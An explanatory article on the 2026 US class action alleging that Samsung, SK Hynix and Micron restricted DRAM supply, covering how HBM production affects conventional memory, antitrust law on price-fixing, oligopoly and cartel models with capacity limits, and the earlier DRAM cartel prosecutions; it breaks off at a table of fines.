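# GPU memory price-fixing allegations and the supply of AI accelerators

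## How accelerator memory is made and sold, and what counts as price-fixing

Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and Micron Technology make nearly all of the world's dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory of computers, phones, graphics cards and AI hardware. On 25 June 2026, 17 consumers and small businesses filed a proposed class action against the three companies in a US federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to hold back supplies of ordinary DRAM while its price rose sharply. Judge Noël Wise let the case go ahead on 14 November, according to LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026), but the plaintiffs have yet to prove their claims.

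The complaint concerns conventional DRAM, the standard memory in PCs and servers. AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models (graphics processing units, or GPUs, are the best known), mostly use a more expensive kind called high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Manufacturers make both on the same production lines, so the dispute over conventional DRAM prices also involves AI hardware. The plaintiffs allege that the manufacturers restricted the supply of conventional DRAM partly by moving into HBM.

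### The kinds of memory

DRAM holds the data that a processor is working on. It stores each bit in a cell as a tiny electric charge that leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second and loses its data when the power goes off. Flash memory keeps its data without power but is far slower to read. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, by two Google engineers, Ma and Patterson (2026), gives rough read times of tens of microseconds for flash and 10 to 100 nanoseconds for DRAM.

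Manufacturers sell several forms of DRAM, which differ mainly in how they connect to the processor and less in their memory cells. Conventional DRAM is mostly DDR4 and its successor DDR5, sold on modules that plug into a computer's main board. A low-power variant, LPDDR, is used in phones and thin laptops. GDDR, the graphics version, comes as chips soldered around the processor instead of on a plug-in module, because short wires can carry faster signals. HBM is a stack of several DRAM dies (a die is a single chip cut from a silicon wafer) that sits beside the processor in the same package, connected by so many wires that no single wire has to be especially fast.

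HBM's advantage is bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver each second. In Ma and Patterson's comparison, one stack of HBM4, the generation introduced in 2026, holds 48 gigabytes and delivers 1,638 gigabytes a second. A DDR5 module holds more, 64 gigabytes, but delivers only 51 gigabytes a second. That is fast enough for most of what a PC does but far too slow for a large language model.

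A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, the processor has to fetch the model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and the KV cache (a running record of the conversation). It does little arithmetic on each byte it fetches. Each GPU in Nvidia's GB200 system has 192 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second, according to the chip analysts Patel, Xie and Bennett in *Scaling the Memory Wall* (2025). If the weights and cache fill that memory and every token needs all of it, one pass takes 24 milliseconds, which caps the output at about 42 tokens a second for each conversation. Three DDR5 modules could hold the same data but would need about 1.25 seconds per token.

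Operators ease the limit by batching, which means serving many users from one reading of the weights. The limit also eases when a model reads a prompt, because the processor can take in all the prompt's tokens at once and arithmetic becomes the slower part. *Total Recall*, by the William Blair equity analysts Naji and Bilbao (2026), describes how Nvidia used this difference in designing Rubin CPX, an accelerator for long prompts that carries GDDR7 instead of HBM. But users spend most of their wait on the model writing its answer, and memory has been falling behind. Ma and Patterson calculate that from 2012 to 2022 the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth 17-fold. Patel and colleagues add that model builders soon fill whatever extra memory a new chip offers. Each generation of accelerator has tended to need more HBM than the last.

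### From wafer to data centre

A GPU of Nvidia's Rubin generation carries eight stacks of HBM4. This memory starts as a silicon wafer at Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron, which TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026) lists as suppliers to the Rubin platform. The early steps are the same as for any DRAM, and Jishnu and Ansari (2026), in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*, stress that the same lines make standard memory. For HBM, the manufacturer then etches holes through the silicon and fills them with metal to form through-silicon vias, which carry power and signals between dies. It also grinds the wafer thin and adds solder bumps to both faces. Patel and colleagues report that the tools for the vias are the main bottleneck when a firm converts a conventional line to HBM.

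The memory maker then bonds eight, twelve or more DRAM dies on top of a base die, a logic chip that manages the traffic to and from the stack. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the base die for SK Hynix, and Micron expects TSMC to make its base dies from the HBM4E generation on. Samsung makes its own. The memory company or its contractor also packages and tests the finished stack before delivering it. *Five Fun HBM Facts*, from the industry newsletter mkwsemiconductors, makes this point in correcting diagrams that put the stacking at a later stage.

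TSMC fabricates the processor to Nvidia's design, using wafers and tools very different from those used for memory. An HBM3E stack needs more than a thousand wires to its processor, far too many for a circuit board, so the stacks and the processor sit side by side on an interposer, a base with very fine wiring. Joining them this way is called advanced packaging, and TSMC does it for most accelerators under the name CoWoS. When the packaging lines are full, extra memory does not lead to more accelerators. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, finds that interposer and stacking capacity, along with the shortage of HBM, has repeatedly limited how many accelerators the industry could build.

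Nvidia sells the packaged GPUs, largely in complete server systems, to cloud companies, which use them or rent them out. Google also designs its own accelerator, the TPU, which Broadcom helps turn into chips, and Amazon buys HBM directly to lower its costs. All these servers also need conventional DRAM for their ordinary processors. This part of the demand is growing because AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, rely on ordinary processors to coordinate the work. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) describes servers moving from one ordinary processor for every four GPUs towards one for every GPU. An AI data centre therefore adds to demand for conventional DRAM while its HBM uses up wafers that could have been used to make it.

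### What a gigabyte of HBM costs in ordinary memory

A wafer yields far fewer gigabytes of HBM than of DDR5. According to TrendForce, Micron's executive vice-president Sumit Sadana told an investor forum in August 2026 that making 100 bits of HBM3E uses the wafer capacity that could make around 300 bits of DDR, and that the ratio would worsen to nearly four to one by HBM4E. S&P Global (2026) reported in June that another Micron executive, Manish Bhatia, had said HBM needs more than three times the wafer capacity per bit.

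Micron is a defendant, and the ratio favours its account of the shortage, so an outside check is useful. Naji and Bilbao also use a factor of three, though they may have taken it from the industry. Patel and colleagues give physical evidence. The vias take up room, and SK Hynix fitted 0.296 gigabits into each square millimetre of one DDR4 chip but only 0.16 into its HBM3, which therefore needs 1.85 times the silicon per bit. To reach three, defects and other losses would have to add a further factor of about 1.6.

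Some of that comes from stacking, where one bad bond can ruin a whole stack of good dies. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, eight bonds leave 92% of stacks intact and twelve leave 89%, and real losses are worse because small misalignments add up. Patel and colleagues think the larger losses come earlier, on the wafer, where all three makers get fewer good dies than they do with conventional products. The density figures come from one company and from older generations, so the split is rough, but they do make a ratio of three to one believable.

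The GB200's GPU has 192 gigabytes of HBM3E. At three to one, the wafers behind it could have produced 576 gigabytes of conventional DRAM, enough for nine 64-gigabyte server modules or 36 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. After counting the HBM3E, the net loss in memory output is 384 gigabytes. For 100,000 GPUs, the forgone conventional DRAM would have equipped 3.6 million such laptops. For Rubin Ultra, a later design for which Patel and colleagues expected 1,024 gigabytes of HBM4E, the forgone conventional DRAM at four to one would be about 4,100 gigabytes per GPU.

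These calculations apply when a maker moves wafers to HBM that it would otherwise have used for conventional DRAM. Building a new line for HBM, or restarting an idle one, does not reduce existing output. By January 2026, though, SK Hynix was giving more than half of its DRAM wafers to HBM, according to Naji and Bilbao. If a gigabyte of HBM takes three times as many wafers as a gigabyte of conventional DRAM, a firm that splits its wafers evenly gets only a quarter of its gigabytes as HBM, and its total output is a third lower than if it had made only conventional DRAM.

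The ratio also determines the price at which switching to HBM is profitable. If a gigabyte of HBM uses three times the wafer, it must sell for three times as much to bring in the same revenue per wafer, and for more to cover the vias and stacking. Naji and Bilbao put the premium at three to four times the price of DDR, with better margins on HBM, so each maker had its own reason to switch. Conventional memory prices then jumped, and in the first quarter of 2026 a wafer of HBM brought in less than a wafer of DDR5 server modules, according to TrendForce estimates reported in Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* (2026). A move into HBM in 2024 therefore needs no special explanation, but a move in 2026 is harder to explain unless contracts already signed account for it.

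### Contract prices, spot prices and supply agreements

Large buyers such as PC makers and cloud companies buy most of their conventional DRAM at contract prices, which they negotiate with the manufacturers for regular deliveries, usually by the month or the quarter. The spot price is what a buyer pays for a small lot available immediately, typically from a distributor or trader. Spot prices react within days and can swing widely even when little memory is traded. Contract prices move later, but they are a better guide to what most buyers pay because they cover far more of the memory sold.

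TrendForce, a market research firm, is a standard source for contract prices, which it usually reports as a change from the previous quarter. In February 2026 it raised its first-quarter forecast for conventional DRAM from a 55–60% increase to 90–95%, which would nearly double the price in three months (Fleischer, 2026, *How AI Broke the Memory Market*).

HBM buyers and makers settle volumes and prices around a year ahead. Micron had allotted its entire 2026 HBM output by the end of 2025, and by the second quarter of 2026 the industry was negotiating over 2027. This helps explain how conventional DRAM could overtake HBM in revenue per wafer, since conventional DRAM prices could rise quickly while HBM prices were largely set.

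Commitments grew even longer in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that by June, Micron had signed 16 supply agreements running to 2030, with customers that included four of the largest cloud companies and nine smaller automotive suppliers. The contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the customer must pay even if it no longer wants the memory. Each has a price floor and a price ceiling, with the ceiling near the market level of the second quarter of 2026. Customers put up $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit as security.

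A long-term supply contract protects the buyer if a shortage worsens and gives the maker some assurance that a new factory will have customers. It also leaves less memory for other buyers. The plaintiffs treat the three makers' long-term HBM contracts as a way to keep supply out of the conventional memory market, but buyers who fear a shortage would ask for similar contracts whether or not their suppliers had colluded.

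### Price-fixing and ordinary scarcity

Under US law, price-fixing is an agreement among competitors to raise, lower, maintain or stabilise prices. The agreement can be written or spoken, or a court can infer it from conduct, according to Federal Trade Commission (FTC) guidance. An agreement to limit production, the kind at issue in the DRAM suit, is just as illegal because a smaller supply drives up the price. For example, the FTC once challenged oil importers that had jointly refused to sell lubricants in Puerto Rico to try to force the repeal of an environmental fee. Once a plaintiff has proved a plain price-fixing agreement, the defendants cannot justify it by arguing that their prices were reasonable or that they needed to avoid ruinous competition.

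The law allows a firm to charge a high price or to match a rival's. Petrol stations post their prices on large signs, for example, and each can match the station across the road within the hour without the two communicating. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism: rivals in a concentrated market watch and anticipate one another, and each decides alone. It can hurt buyers as much as a cartel does, but it is lawful in the United States. A plaintiff without direct proof of an agreement must therefore show plus factors, which are facts beyond the similar conduct that make an agreement more likely than independent choice. The FTC gives the example of a pattern of identical contract terms that nobody can justify with a legitimate business reason. Conduct that would have lost a firm money unless its rivals did the same can also count, which is why the plaintiffs allege that the makers cut supply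 "contrary to all economic and business logic" (quoted in MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron accused in US of fixing DRAM prices*, 2026).

A rise in price alone can produce the high profits that many people take as proof of price-fixing. The usual measure of profit is gross margin, the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of making the goods sold, but not research, interest or tax. If a gigabyte costs $3 to make, a price of $4 gives a gross margin of 25%, the bottom of the range that Naji and Bilbao give for DRAM in the past. With no change at the factory, a price of $16 gives 81%, the figure that Micron forecast for its fiscal third quarter of 2026.

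Economists call the extra $12 a scarcity rent when it exists because supply cannot meet demand. If the makers can produce only 100 units and buyers want many more at $4, the price rises until buyers want only 100. If that happens at $16, everyone pays $16, and the makers don't have to communicate with each other to get that price. If the makers could have produced 130 units but agreed to stop at 100, the price would still be $16 and the margin 81%, because buyers would face the same supply.

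Prices can rise together whether sellers collude or act independently. The FTC gives the example of wheat farmers, whose prices all rise after a drought, and says a surge in demand can have the same effect on any product in limited supply. Higher costs can also raise prices. Ma and Patterson found that the price of HBM per gigabyte rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, which they attribute to the growing difficulty of making and packaging the stacks. They attribute the 2026 surge in prices across all memory to unexpected demand. Their employer buys a great deal of HBM and has no obvious motive to excuse its suppliers, but their engineering paper mentions the 2026 surge only in passing and doesn't test for collusion.

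Even the size of the price increase depends on what is measured. LitNews reports an alleged rise of 697% over 18 months, while Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit* puts it at 500%. Neither figure means much unless the reader knows the product, the starting date and whether the prices are contract or spot. To determine whether the makers produced 100 units because their factories could make no more or because they had agreed on that number, a court needs evidence other than prices: production records, each firm's own estimate of what it would have earned by producing more, and any communications between the companies.

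## What economic theory predicts when a few firms have limited capacity

A simple model shows when scarcity leads to the same price as an agreement between firms. Three equal firms sell an identical product that costs 10 per unit to make. If they sell Q units in total, the price is 100 − Q. The numbers don't represent any real memory chip, but like Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the firms must decide how much to produce, what to charge and whether to build more capacity.

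### Three outcomes with ample capacity

If the firms had unlimited capacity and each took the market price as given, each would keep producing as long as a unit sold for more than the 10 it costs to make. Output would rise to 90, the price would fall to 10, and no firm would earn more than its costs.

Three large firms would notice, however, that their own output moves the price. The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed this case in 1838. Each firm picks its most profitable quantity, given what the others produce. If the other two make R units between them, a firm that makes q units earns q × (90 − R − q), which is highest at q = (90 − R)/2. Since the firms are identical, R = 2q, so each makes 22.5 units, the only quantity at which no firm would gain by changing its output. Total output is 67.5, the price is 32.5 and each firm earns 22.5 × 22.5 = 506.25. The price is more than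 three times the cost even though the firms have made no agreement.

A cartel would choose the total output Q that maximizes joint profit, Q × (90 − Q). It would produce 45 units and sell them at 55 each, for a joint profit of 2,025, or 675 per firm.

Joseph Bertrand objected to Cournot's model in 1883 because firms set prices, not quantities. If one firm can take the whole market by charging slightly less than its rivals, the price should fall to cost even with only two sellers. Kreps and Scheinkman (1983), in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes*, showed that Cournot's result can still hold when firms compete on price. In their model, two firms choose how much capacity to build, see each other's choice and then set prices. The only equilibrium is Cournot's outcome, because neither firm builds enough to make a price war worthwhile. This holds even when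 capacity costs little compared with production, provided it costs something. Kreps and Scheinkman did not offer the model as an accurate picture of any industry, but memory makers do commit to factories long before they set prices, so Cournot's outcome is a better benchmark for them than a price equal to cost.

### When the factories are full

If each firm can instead make only 15 units, the three can make at most 45. Price-taking firms run at full capacity at any price above 10. Cournot firms do too, since each would make 22.5 units if it could. A cartel also makes 45 units, because that is the output that maximizes its profit. In all three cases the price is 55 and each firm earns 675.

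*Price-Setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints* (Brock and Scheinkman, 1981) shows that, for any number of price-setting firms, the competitive and collusive prices are the same as long as the industry's total capacity is no greater than the output a monopolist would choose.

The outcomes separate as capacity grows:

| Total capacity | Price with price-taking firms | Price with Cournot firms | Price with a cartel |
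|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 55 |
| 67.5 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 55 |
| 90 | 10 | 32.5 | 55 |

With a combined capacity of 60 units, independent firms produce all 60 and the price falls to 40. A cartel would leave a quarter of that capacity idle to keep the price at 55. With a combined capacity of 90, even independent firms competing on quantity (Cournot firms) produce only 67.5. According to *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026), each of two such firms produces its Cournot quantity or its full capacity, whichever is less. If firms that can each make 30 units set prices instead of quantities, Brock and Scheinkman's formulas give no stable single price, and the firms vary their prices unpredictably between 17.5 and 25.

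Idle capacity is therefore better evidence of withholding than a high price is, but it does not prove an agreement. The Cournot firms with capacity for 90 units leave a quarter of it unused without any contact with each other. Regulators of electricity markets face the same difficulty, because a single large generator can withhold capacity without colluding. It can keep a plant off the market or offer its power at a price so high that nobody accepts. *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2025) describes such withholding as notoriously hard to prove.

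A surge in demand can raise the price even while the firms expand. Suppose the firms increase capacity from 45 to 60 units, while demand grows so that the price becomes 150 − Q. The 60 units then sell at 90, up from 55. To bring the price back to 55, the firms would need capacity for 95 units. A cartel facing this demand would want to sell 70 units, 10 more than the factories can make, so it would have no reason to hold back current output.

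### What a price cap does

Suppose a government caps the price at 20 while demand is back at 100 − Q and capacity is 45. Buyers now want 80 units, 35 more than the manufacturers can supply. The manufacturers receive 35 less per unit than at the uncapped price of 55, or 1,575 less in total, and the buyers who get units at 20 gain that amount. If those buyers can resell, the price for everyone else returns to 55, because buyers still want exactly 45 units at that price. A trader who buys at 20 and sells at 55 then collects the scarcity rent that used to go to the manufacturer.

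Without resale, some units go to buyers who value them less than others who get none. If the manufacturers distribute the 45 units at random among buyers willing to pay at least 20, the average unit goes to a buyer who values it at 60, compared with 77.5 in an open market. Buyers as a group still gain 787.5, but that is only half of what the manufacturers lose, and the other half is wasted because the units don't all go to the buyers who value them most.

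The same cap is much more effective against a cartel with idle factories. If the cartel has capacity for 90 units and cannot charge more than 20, it no longer gains by limiting output to 45. Each extra unit up to 80 sells for 20, costs 10 to make and doesn't lower the price of the others, so output rises to 80 and every buyer willing to pay 20 gets a unit. A cap can therefore bring idle capacity into use, but in a true shortage it mainly changes who receives the rent.

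It can also make a shortage last. If new capacity costs 15 per unit in each period, on top of the production cost of 10, building it is profitable at a price of 55 but not at 20.

### When collusion lasts

A cartel with idle capacity has to prevent cheating. Suppose each of three firms could make 30 units or more but has agreed to make 15. If two keep to the agreement, the third earns the most by making (90 − 30)/2 = 30 units. The price falls to 40, and the cheating firm earns 900 instead of 675, while the other two earn only 450 each. If the firms dealt with each other only once, all three would cheat.

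Firms that compete year after year also have future profits to lose. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, modelled an oligopoly as a game that the same firms repeat forever. Fudenberg and Maskin later noted that he was one of the first to study such games with players who discount the future. In the simplest kind of agreement, each firm produces its cartel quantity until one cheats, and then all return permanently to Cournot competition.

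The discount factor, δ, measures how much a firm values the future: it is what 1 of profit in the next period is worth today. Keeping to the agreement earns 675 in every period, which is worth 675/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating earns 900 once and 506.25 in every later period. The agreement lasts if

675/(1 − δ) ≥ 900 + 506.25 × δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives 393.75 × δ ≥ 225, so δ must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57. For N firms, Brock and Scheinkman's general condition is that δ/(1 − δ) must be at least (N + 1)²/(4N). The minimum δ rises with the number of firms, reaching about 0.75 with ten, which is one reason cartels are easier to sustain in concentrated industries.

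Most firms would easily meet the requirement to value a dollar of profit next period at no less than 4/7 of a dollar now. That threshold corresponds to an interest rate of 75% per period, where a period is the time rivals need to notice cheating and respond. At an interest rate of 10% a year, cheating would be profitable only if it went unnoticed for almost six years. But the calculation shows only that three firms could sustain an agreement. They could also compete in every period, and no firm would gain by being the only one to stop competing.

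Less patient firms can settle for a milder restriction on output. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a course chapter on implicit cartels, sets out the method. If δ is 0.5, the three firms cannot hold output at 45, but they can hold it at about 48, with a price of about 52. They could also threaten to punish any cheating more harshly, with all the firms flooding the market for one period before returning to the agreement. At the same δ, they could sustain the full cartel by threatening to make 67.5 units each, which would push the price to zero. Only firms with a lot of spare capacity could carry out that threat.

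Capacity limits how much a firm can sell if it cheats on the agreement and how far the price can fall afterwards. The table assumes that the firms choose quantities, agree to produce 15 units each, and go back to setting output independently if any of them cheats.

| Capacity per firm | Profit while cheating | Profit per period afterwards | Lowest δ that sustains the cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 675 | 675 | any |
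| 16 | 704 | 672 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 800 | 600 | 0.625 |
| 22.5 | 843.75 | 506.25 | 0.50 |
| 30 or more | 900 | 506.25 | 0.57 |

If each firm could make only 15 units, it would have nothing extra to sell by cheating. With one spare unit, it would gain 29 by cheating and then lose only 3 per period, so the agreement would be fragile. More spare capacity makes a price war more costly and the agreement easier to keep. Brock and Scheinkman found a similar pattern among firms that set prices, although these firms gain more from cheating because each can sell everything it makes at just under the cartel price. With a capacity of 20 units each, they would need a δ of at least 0.75 to sustain the agreement.

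Unequal capacity is another difficulty for a cartel. Madio and Pignataro (2022), in *Collusion Sustainability with a Capacity Constrained Firm*, studied three firms, one with limited capacity, and found that this firm has little reason to cheat when it is small. The large firms may have more reason to cheat, because a collapse of the agreement hurts them less. If one firm can make only 15 units and the other two face no limit, each large firm earns 625 after a collapse, compared with 506.25 if all three had ample capacity. The large firms therefore need a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.82 to keep to the agreement.

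Economists have also disagreed about whether booms help or hurt cartels. Rotemberg and Saloner's *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984) found that the temptation to cheat is often greater when demand is high. In the three-firm model with ample capacity, if demand rises to 150 − Q for a single period, the gain from cheating grows from 225 to 544, while the later losses stay the same. Staiger and Wolak's *Collusive Pricing with Capacity Constraints in the Presence of Demand Uncertainty* (1992) added capacity limits and found that collusion breaks down in slumps, when capacity stands idle. Their assumption fits a memory shortage better, because firms with 20 units of capacity each would all be at full capacity in the boom and could not cheat by producing more.

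### Why an agreement would have to control investment

If firms at full capacity gain nothing by cheating on output, they also have little need for an agreement about it. But an agreement not to build capacity could keep the price high, because each firm can gain by expanding alone while all of them lose if they expand together. In the earlier example, the three firms sell 15 units each at a price of 55. If one firm adds capacity for 5 more units, the price falls to 50 and its profit rises from 675 to 800, before the cost of the new capacity, while each rival's profit drops to 600. If all three add 5 units, the price falls to 40 and each earns only 600, again before that cost.

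Independent firms would also limit capacity somewhat. Suppose a unit of capacity costs 20 per period, so the full cost of a unit is 30. If Kreps and Scheinkman's result carries over to three firms, each builds capacity for 17.5 units, giving a total of 52.5 and a price of 47.5. Price-taking firms would build a total capacity of 70 units, and a cartel would build 35. Firms can therefore run full factories and charge well above full cost without communicating.

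Rivals can even delay investment together without agreeing to. *A Dynamic Duopoly Investment Game without Commitment under Uncertain Market Expansion* (Boyer, Lasserre and Moreaux, 2011) models two firms that add large production units, which they cannot later sell or undo, as demand grows unpredictably. In some equilibria each firm tries to build first, while in others both wait until demand is higher and then build at the same time, earning more while they wait. Boyer and colleagues call the joint delay tacit collusion, a term economists use whether or not the firms have communicated. Under US law it would count as conscious parallelism unless a plaintiff could prove an agreement.

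This kind of waiting is possible under more conditions when demand is volatile and fast-growing and capital is cheap. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2011) found that it is also more likely when firms already have large capacities and expand in large steps. Memory makers have large capacities and add to them a whole factory at a time, and demand for their chips swings widely. If all three makers delayed building and then expanded together, that alone would be weak evidence of an agreement.

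Communication would be stronger evidence, even in public. *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry* (Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden, 2021) analysed what US airlines told investors on earnings calls. Airlines offered 2% fewer seats in a market when all the established carriers serving it had talked about "capacity discipline". The reduction appeared only when the carriers did so at the same time, which makes it less likely that each was simply announcing its own plans. An airline can withdraw seats much faster than a memory maker can change its factories, but the study suggests how firms might coordinate capacity without a secret meeting.

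*Cartel Formation With Endogenous Capacity and Demand Uncertainty* (Paha, 2013) models firms that decide both whether to collude and how much to invest. Colluding gains them less when their factories are full, because they already have market power. A fall in demand leaves capacity idle and intensifies competition, which makes colluding more valuable. Paha also cites a review of 41 European Commission cartel decisions from 2001 to 2010, which reported tougher competition before the cartel in 28 cases and excess capacity in 13. An investigator looking for the origin of an agreement on memory capacity would therefore have reason to examine the slump before the shortage as well as the shortage.

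Such an agreement could also affect prices after it ended, since the factories that the firms had not built would take time to build. CCLE (2026), a competition research centre at Stellenbosch University, describes a study in which Fagart and Boshoff modelled this effect. Courts often estimate the harm a cartel caused by comparing its prices with those before or after it. Fagart and Boshoff found that these comparisons can be off by as much as 40% when a cartel restricts capacity.

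### Margins stacked along the supply chain

Memory reaches its final user inside another company's product, and that company also adds a margin. Suppose a single designer sells accelerators that each contain one unit of memory, memory is its only cost, and the price of an accelerator is now 100 − Q. If the designer pays w per unit of memory, it earns most by selling (100 − w)/2 accelerators. A memory cartel that knows this sets w at 55, and the designer then sells 22.5 accelerators at 77.5 each.

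If one company made both products, it would sell 45 accelerators at 55. Splitting the work between two firms with market power raises the price by 22.5 and lowers their combined profit from 2,025 to about 1,519. Economists call this double marginalisation, because each firm adds its own margin and ignores the sales this takes from the other. If the memory makers compete as Cournot firms instead, w falls to 32.5 and the accelerator's price to 66.25, though the designer still adds its own margin.

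Scarcity changes this result, because cheaper memory lowers the price of accelerators only if it leads to more of them. If the memory makers can supply only 20 units, the designer sells 20 accelerators at 80. The memory price is 60, which leaves the designer a margin of 20 on each. If a regulator then caps the memory price at 30, the designer would like to sell 35 accelerators but still has memory for only 20. The accelerators still sell at 80, and the designer's margin grows from 20 to 50.

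When capacity is ample, the effect of higher memory prices on accelerator prices depends on how the designer sets its price. In this model, the designer passes on half of any increase. A firm that kept its gross margin at 75% would instead raise its price by $4 for every $1 increase in its costs. Actual margins in memory and accelerators would have to come from company accounts.

### Where memory differs from the model

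Memory makers produce more than one product on the same lines, so a full factory does not always mean full output of conventional DRAM. *Institutional AI* (2026) uses a Cournot model with several products and limited capacity. Suppose each of the three firms has enough wafers for 20 units of conventional DRAM and uses a quarter of them for HBM. Conventional output falls from 60 to 45 and the price rises from 40 to 55, even though every production line is running. A firm could now cheat on an agreement by moving wafers back to conventional DRAM.

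Moving enough of those wafers back from HBM to make one more unit of conventional DRAM would earn a firm a margin of about 45, but it would also lower the price of the firm's other 15 units by 1 each, leaving a net gain of about 30. A firm acting alone would therefore keep the wafers in HBM if they earned more than 30 there. A cartel would also count the loss of 30 on the other members' 30 units, which cancels the gain, so it would keep the wafers in HBM for any profit at all.

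If HBM earns between 30 and 45, it is less profitable per wafer than conventional DRAM, but a firm acting alone would still keep its wafers in HBM. If HBM earns less than 30, keeping them there makes sense only as part of a joint plan or because a contract requires it. TrendForce's estimate that HBM brought in less revenue per wafer than DDR5 server modules in early 2026 therefore does not prove that the makers acted against their own interests. A court would need to know the size of the profit gap and how much HBM each maker had already promised to deliver.

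Long fixed-price contracts give a firm less reason to hold back output. If it has already sold 10 of its 15 units at a fixed price, a fall of 1 in the market price costs it only 5 instead of 15, so its gain from making one more unit rises from about 30 to about 40. A contract whose price follows the market has no such effect. Micron's 2026 agreements, which have both a price floor and a price ceiling, fall between these cases. But contracts can also help a cartel, because a firm that cuts its price wins few customers if most of them have committed to its rivals.

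The model also leaves out learning. Engineers reduce defects as they gain experience with a new chip, so producing more today lowers costs later. If each unit made now saves 5 in future costs, firms behave as if a unit cost 5 instead of 10, and Cournot output rises from 67.5 to 71.25. Limiting output of a new chip therefore costs a firm more than the basic model implies, especially if its rivals keep producing.

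Finally, memory makers must choose their capacity before they know what demand will be. Highfill, Quigg and colleagues found in *The Capacity Decision When Product Demand is Uncertain* that uncertainty leads a firm to build less when capacity is expensive and more when it is cheap. Memory factories are very expensive, so each maker has its own reason to build cautiously. Suppose the three firms together build capacity for 60 units and take the market price as given. If the price is 150 − Q, they sell at 90. If it is 100 − Q, they sell at 40. If it is 70 − Q, they recover only their production cost of 10, with nothing left to pay for the factories.

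## Proven and settled cases: what earlier chip cartels left on the record

In 2005 Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices. Micron also took part but reported the cartel and avoided a fine. All three defendants in the 2026 suit have therefore colluded before, and the guilty pleas describe how they did it. Two other cases, over static memory and graphics processors, relied on emails between rivals and had less clear outcomes.

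### How the DRAM makers fixed prices

The cartel had ten members and ran from July 1998 to June 2002, according to *Antitrust* (2010), the European Commission's announcement of its decision. Besides the three present defendants, the members were Infineon of Germany, Nanya of Taiwan and five Japanese companies: Elpida, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba. They dealt with one another mostly in pairs, sharing confidential information and coordinating the prices they quoted to large makers of PCs and servers.

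US prosecutors charged a shorter period, starting in April 1999, and identified six customers that had bought at fixed prices: Dell, Hewlett-Packard, Compaq, IBM, Apple and Gateway. According to the Department of Justice's *Samsung Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $300 Million Criminal Fine* (2005), Samsung's employees discussed with competitors what to charge a particular customer, agreed on a price and sent out matching quotations. They then exchanged sales figures to check that everyone had kept to the agreement.

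The people involved had influence over prices. Il Ung Kim, Samsung's vice-president of marketing, set the worldwide price guidelines that its sales staff used. In his *Plea Agreement* (2007) with the Department of Justice, Kim admitted exchanging prices with other DRAM makers, reaching understandings with them and encouraging colleagues to take part.

Sun Microsystems, a server maker, bought memory by auction, so the cartel had to rig the bids. Elpida's vice-president of sales, D. James Sogas, coordinated bids for two Sun auctions, in December 2001 and March 2002, according to the Department of Justice's *Elpida Memory Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty* (2006). The department's *Japanese Company Agrees To Plead Guilty To Participating In DRAM Price-Fixing Conspiracy* (2006) reports that Elpida and another producer divided the March order between themselves in advance, then submitted complementary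 bids, which look competitive but serve only to produce the result the bidders have already chosen.

In its *Plea Agreement* (2005) with the Department of Justice, Samsung accepted that it had added substantial capacity and expanded production during the conspiracy, rather than cutting output as a cartel does in the simple picture. DRAM prices fell sharply at times, and the conspirators sometimes agreed only to slow the fall, with mixed success. In other periods they agreed on price increases and got some customers to pay them.

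A memory maker can therefore build factories and fix prices at the same time, so evidence of expansion would not clear the makers today. But the old cartel fixed the prices that particular customers paid, whereas the plaintiffs in 2026 allege an agreement to hold back supply from the whole market. The old guilty pleas contain no example of such an agreement.

### How the cartel came to light

AnandTech's *DRAM Price Fixing* reports that large US computer makers complained to the Justice Department in 2002 that memory prices had stayed high through an economic slowdown. *Chip maker fined $185 million for price fixing*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons, instead traces the inquiry to steep price rises in 2001. In both accounts prices raised the suspicion, but prosecutors built their case on what the companies and their employees told them.

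Competition authorities encourage cartel members to confess by offering immunity to the first one that reports the others. Micron reported the cartel to the European Commission in 2002. It also escaped prosecution under the equivalent US programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits*. The Commission gave partial reductions to companies that cooperated later, cutting Infineon's fine by 45%, Hynix's by 27% and Samsung's by 18%.

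In the United States, Infineon pleaded guilty first, in October 2004, and promised to help prosecutors investigate the rest of the industry. Hynix, Samsung and Elpida followed over the next 18 months. Samsung agreed to hand over documents held abroad, which a US grand jury could not have obtained by subpoena, according to the Department of Justice's *Joint Sentencing Memorandum* (2005).

Micron cooperated with the investigation, but one of its employees obstructed it at the start. The grand jury subpoenaed Micron's documents in June 2002, the month the charged conspiracy ended. Alfred Censullo, a regional sales manager, later admitted that he had withheld and altered some of them, and he served six months of home detention for obstruction of justice.

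### Fines and prison terms

The Justice Department charged four companies and the Commission fined nine.

| Company | US criminal fine | Executives who accepted prison terms for price-fixing | EU fine |
|---|---|---|---|
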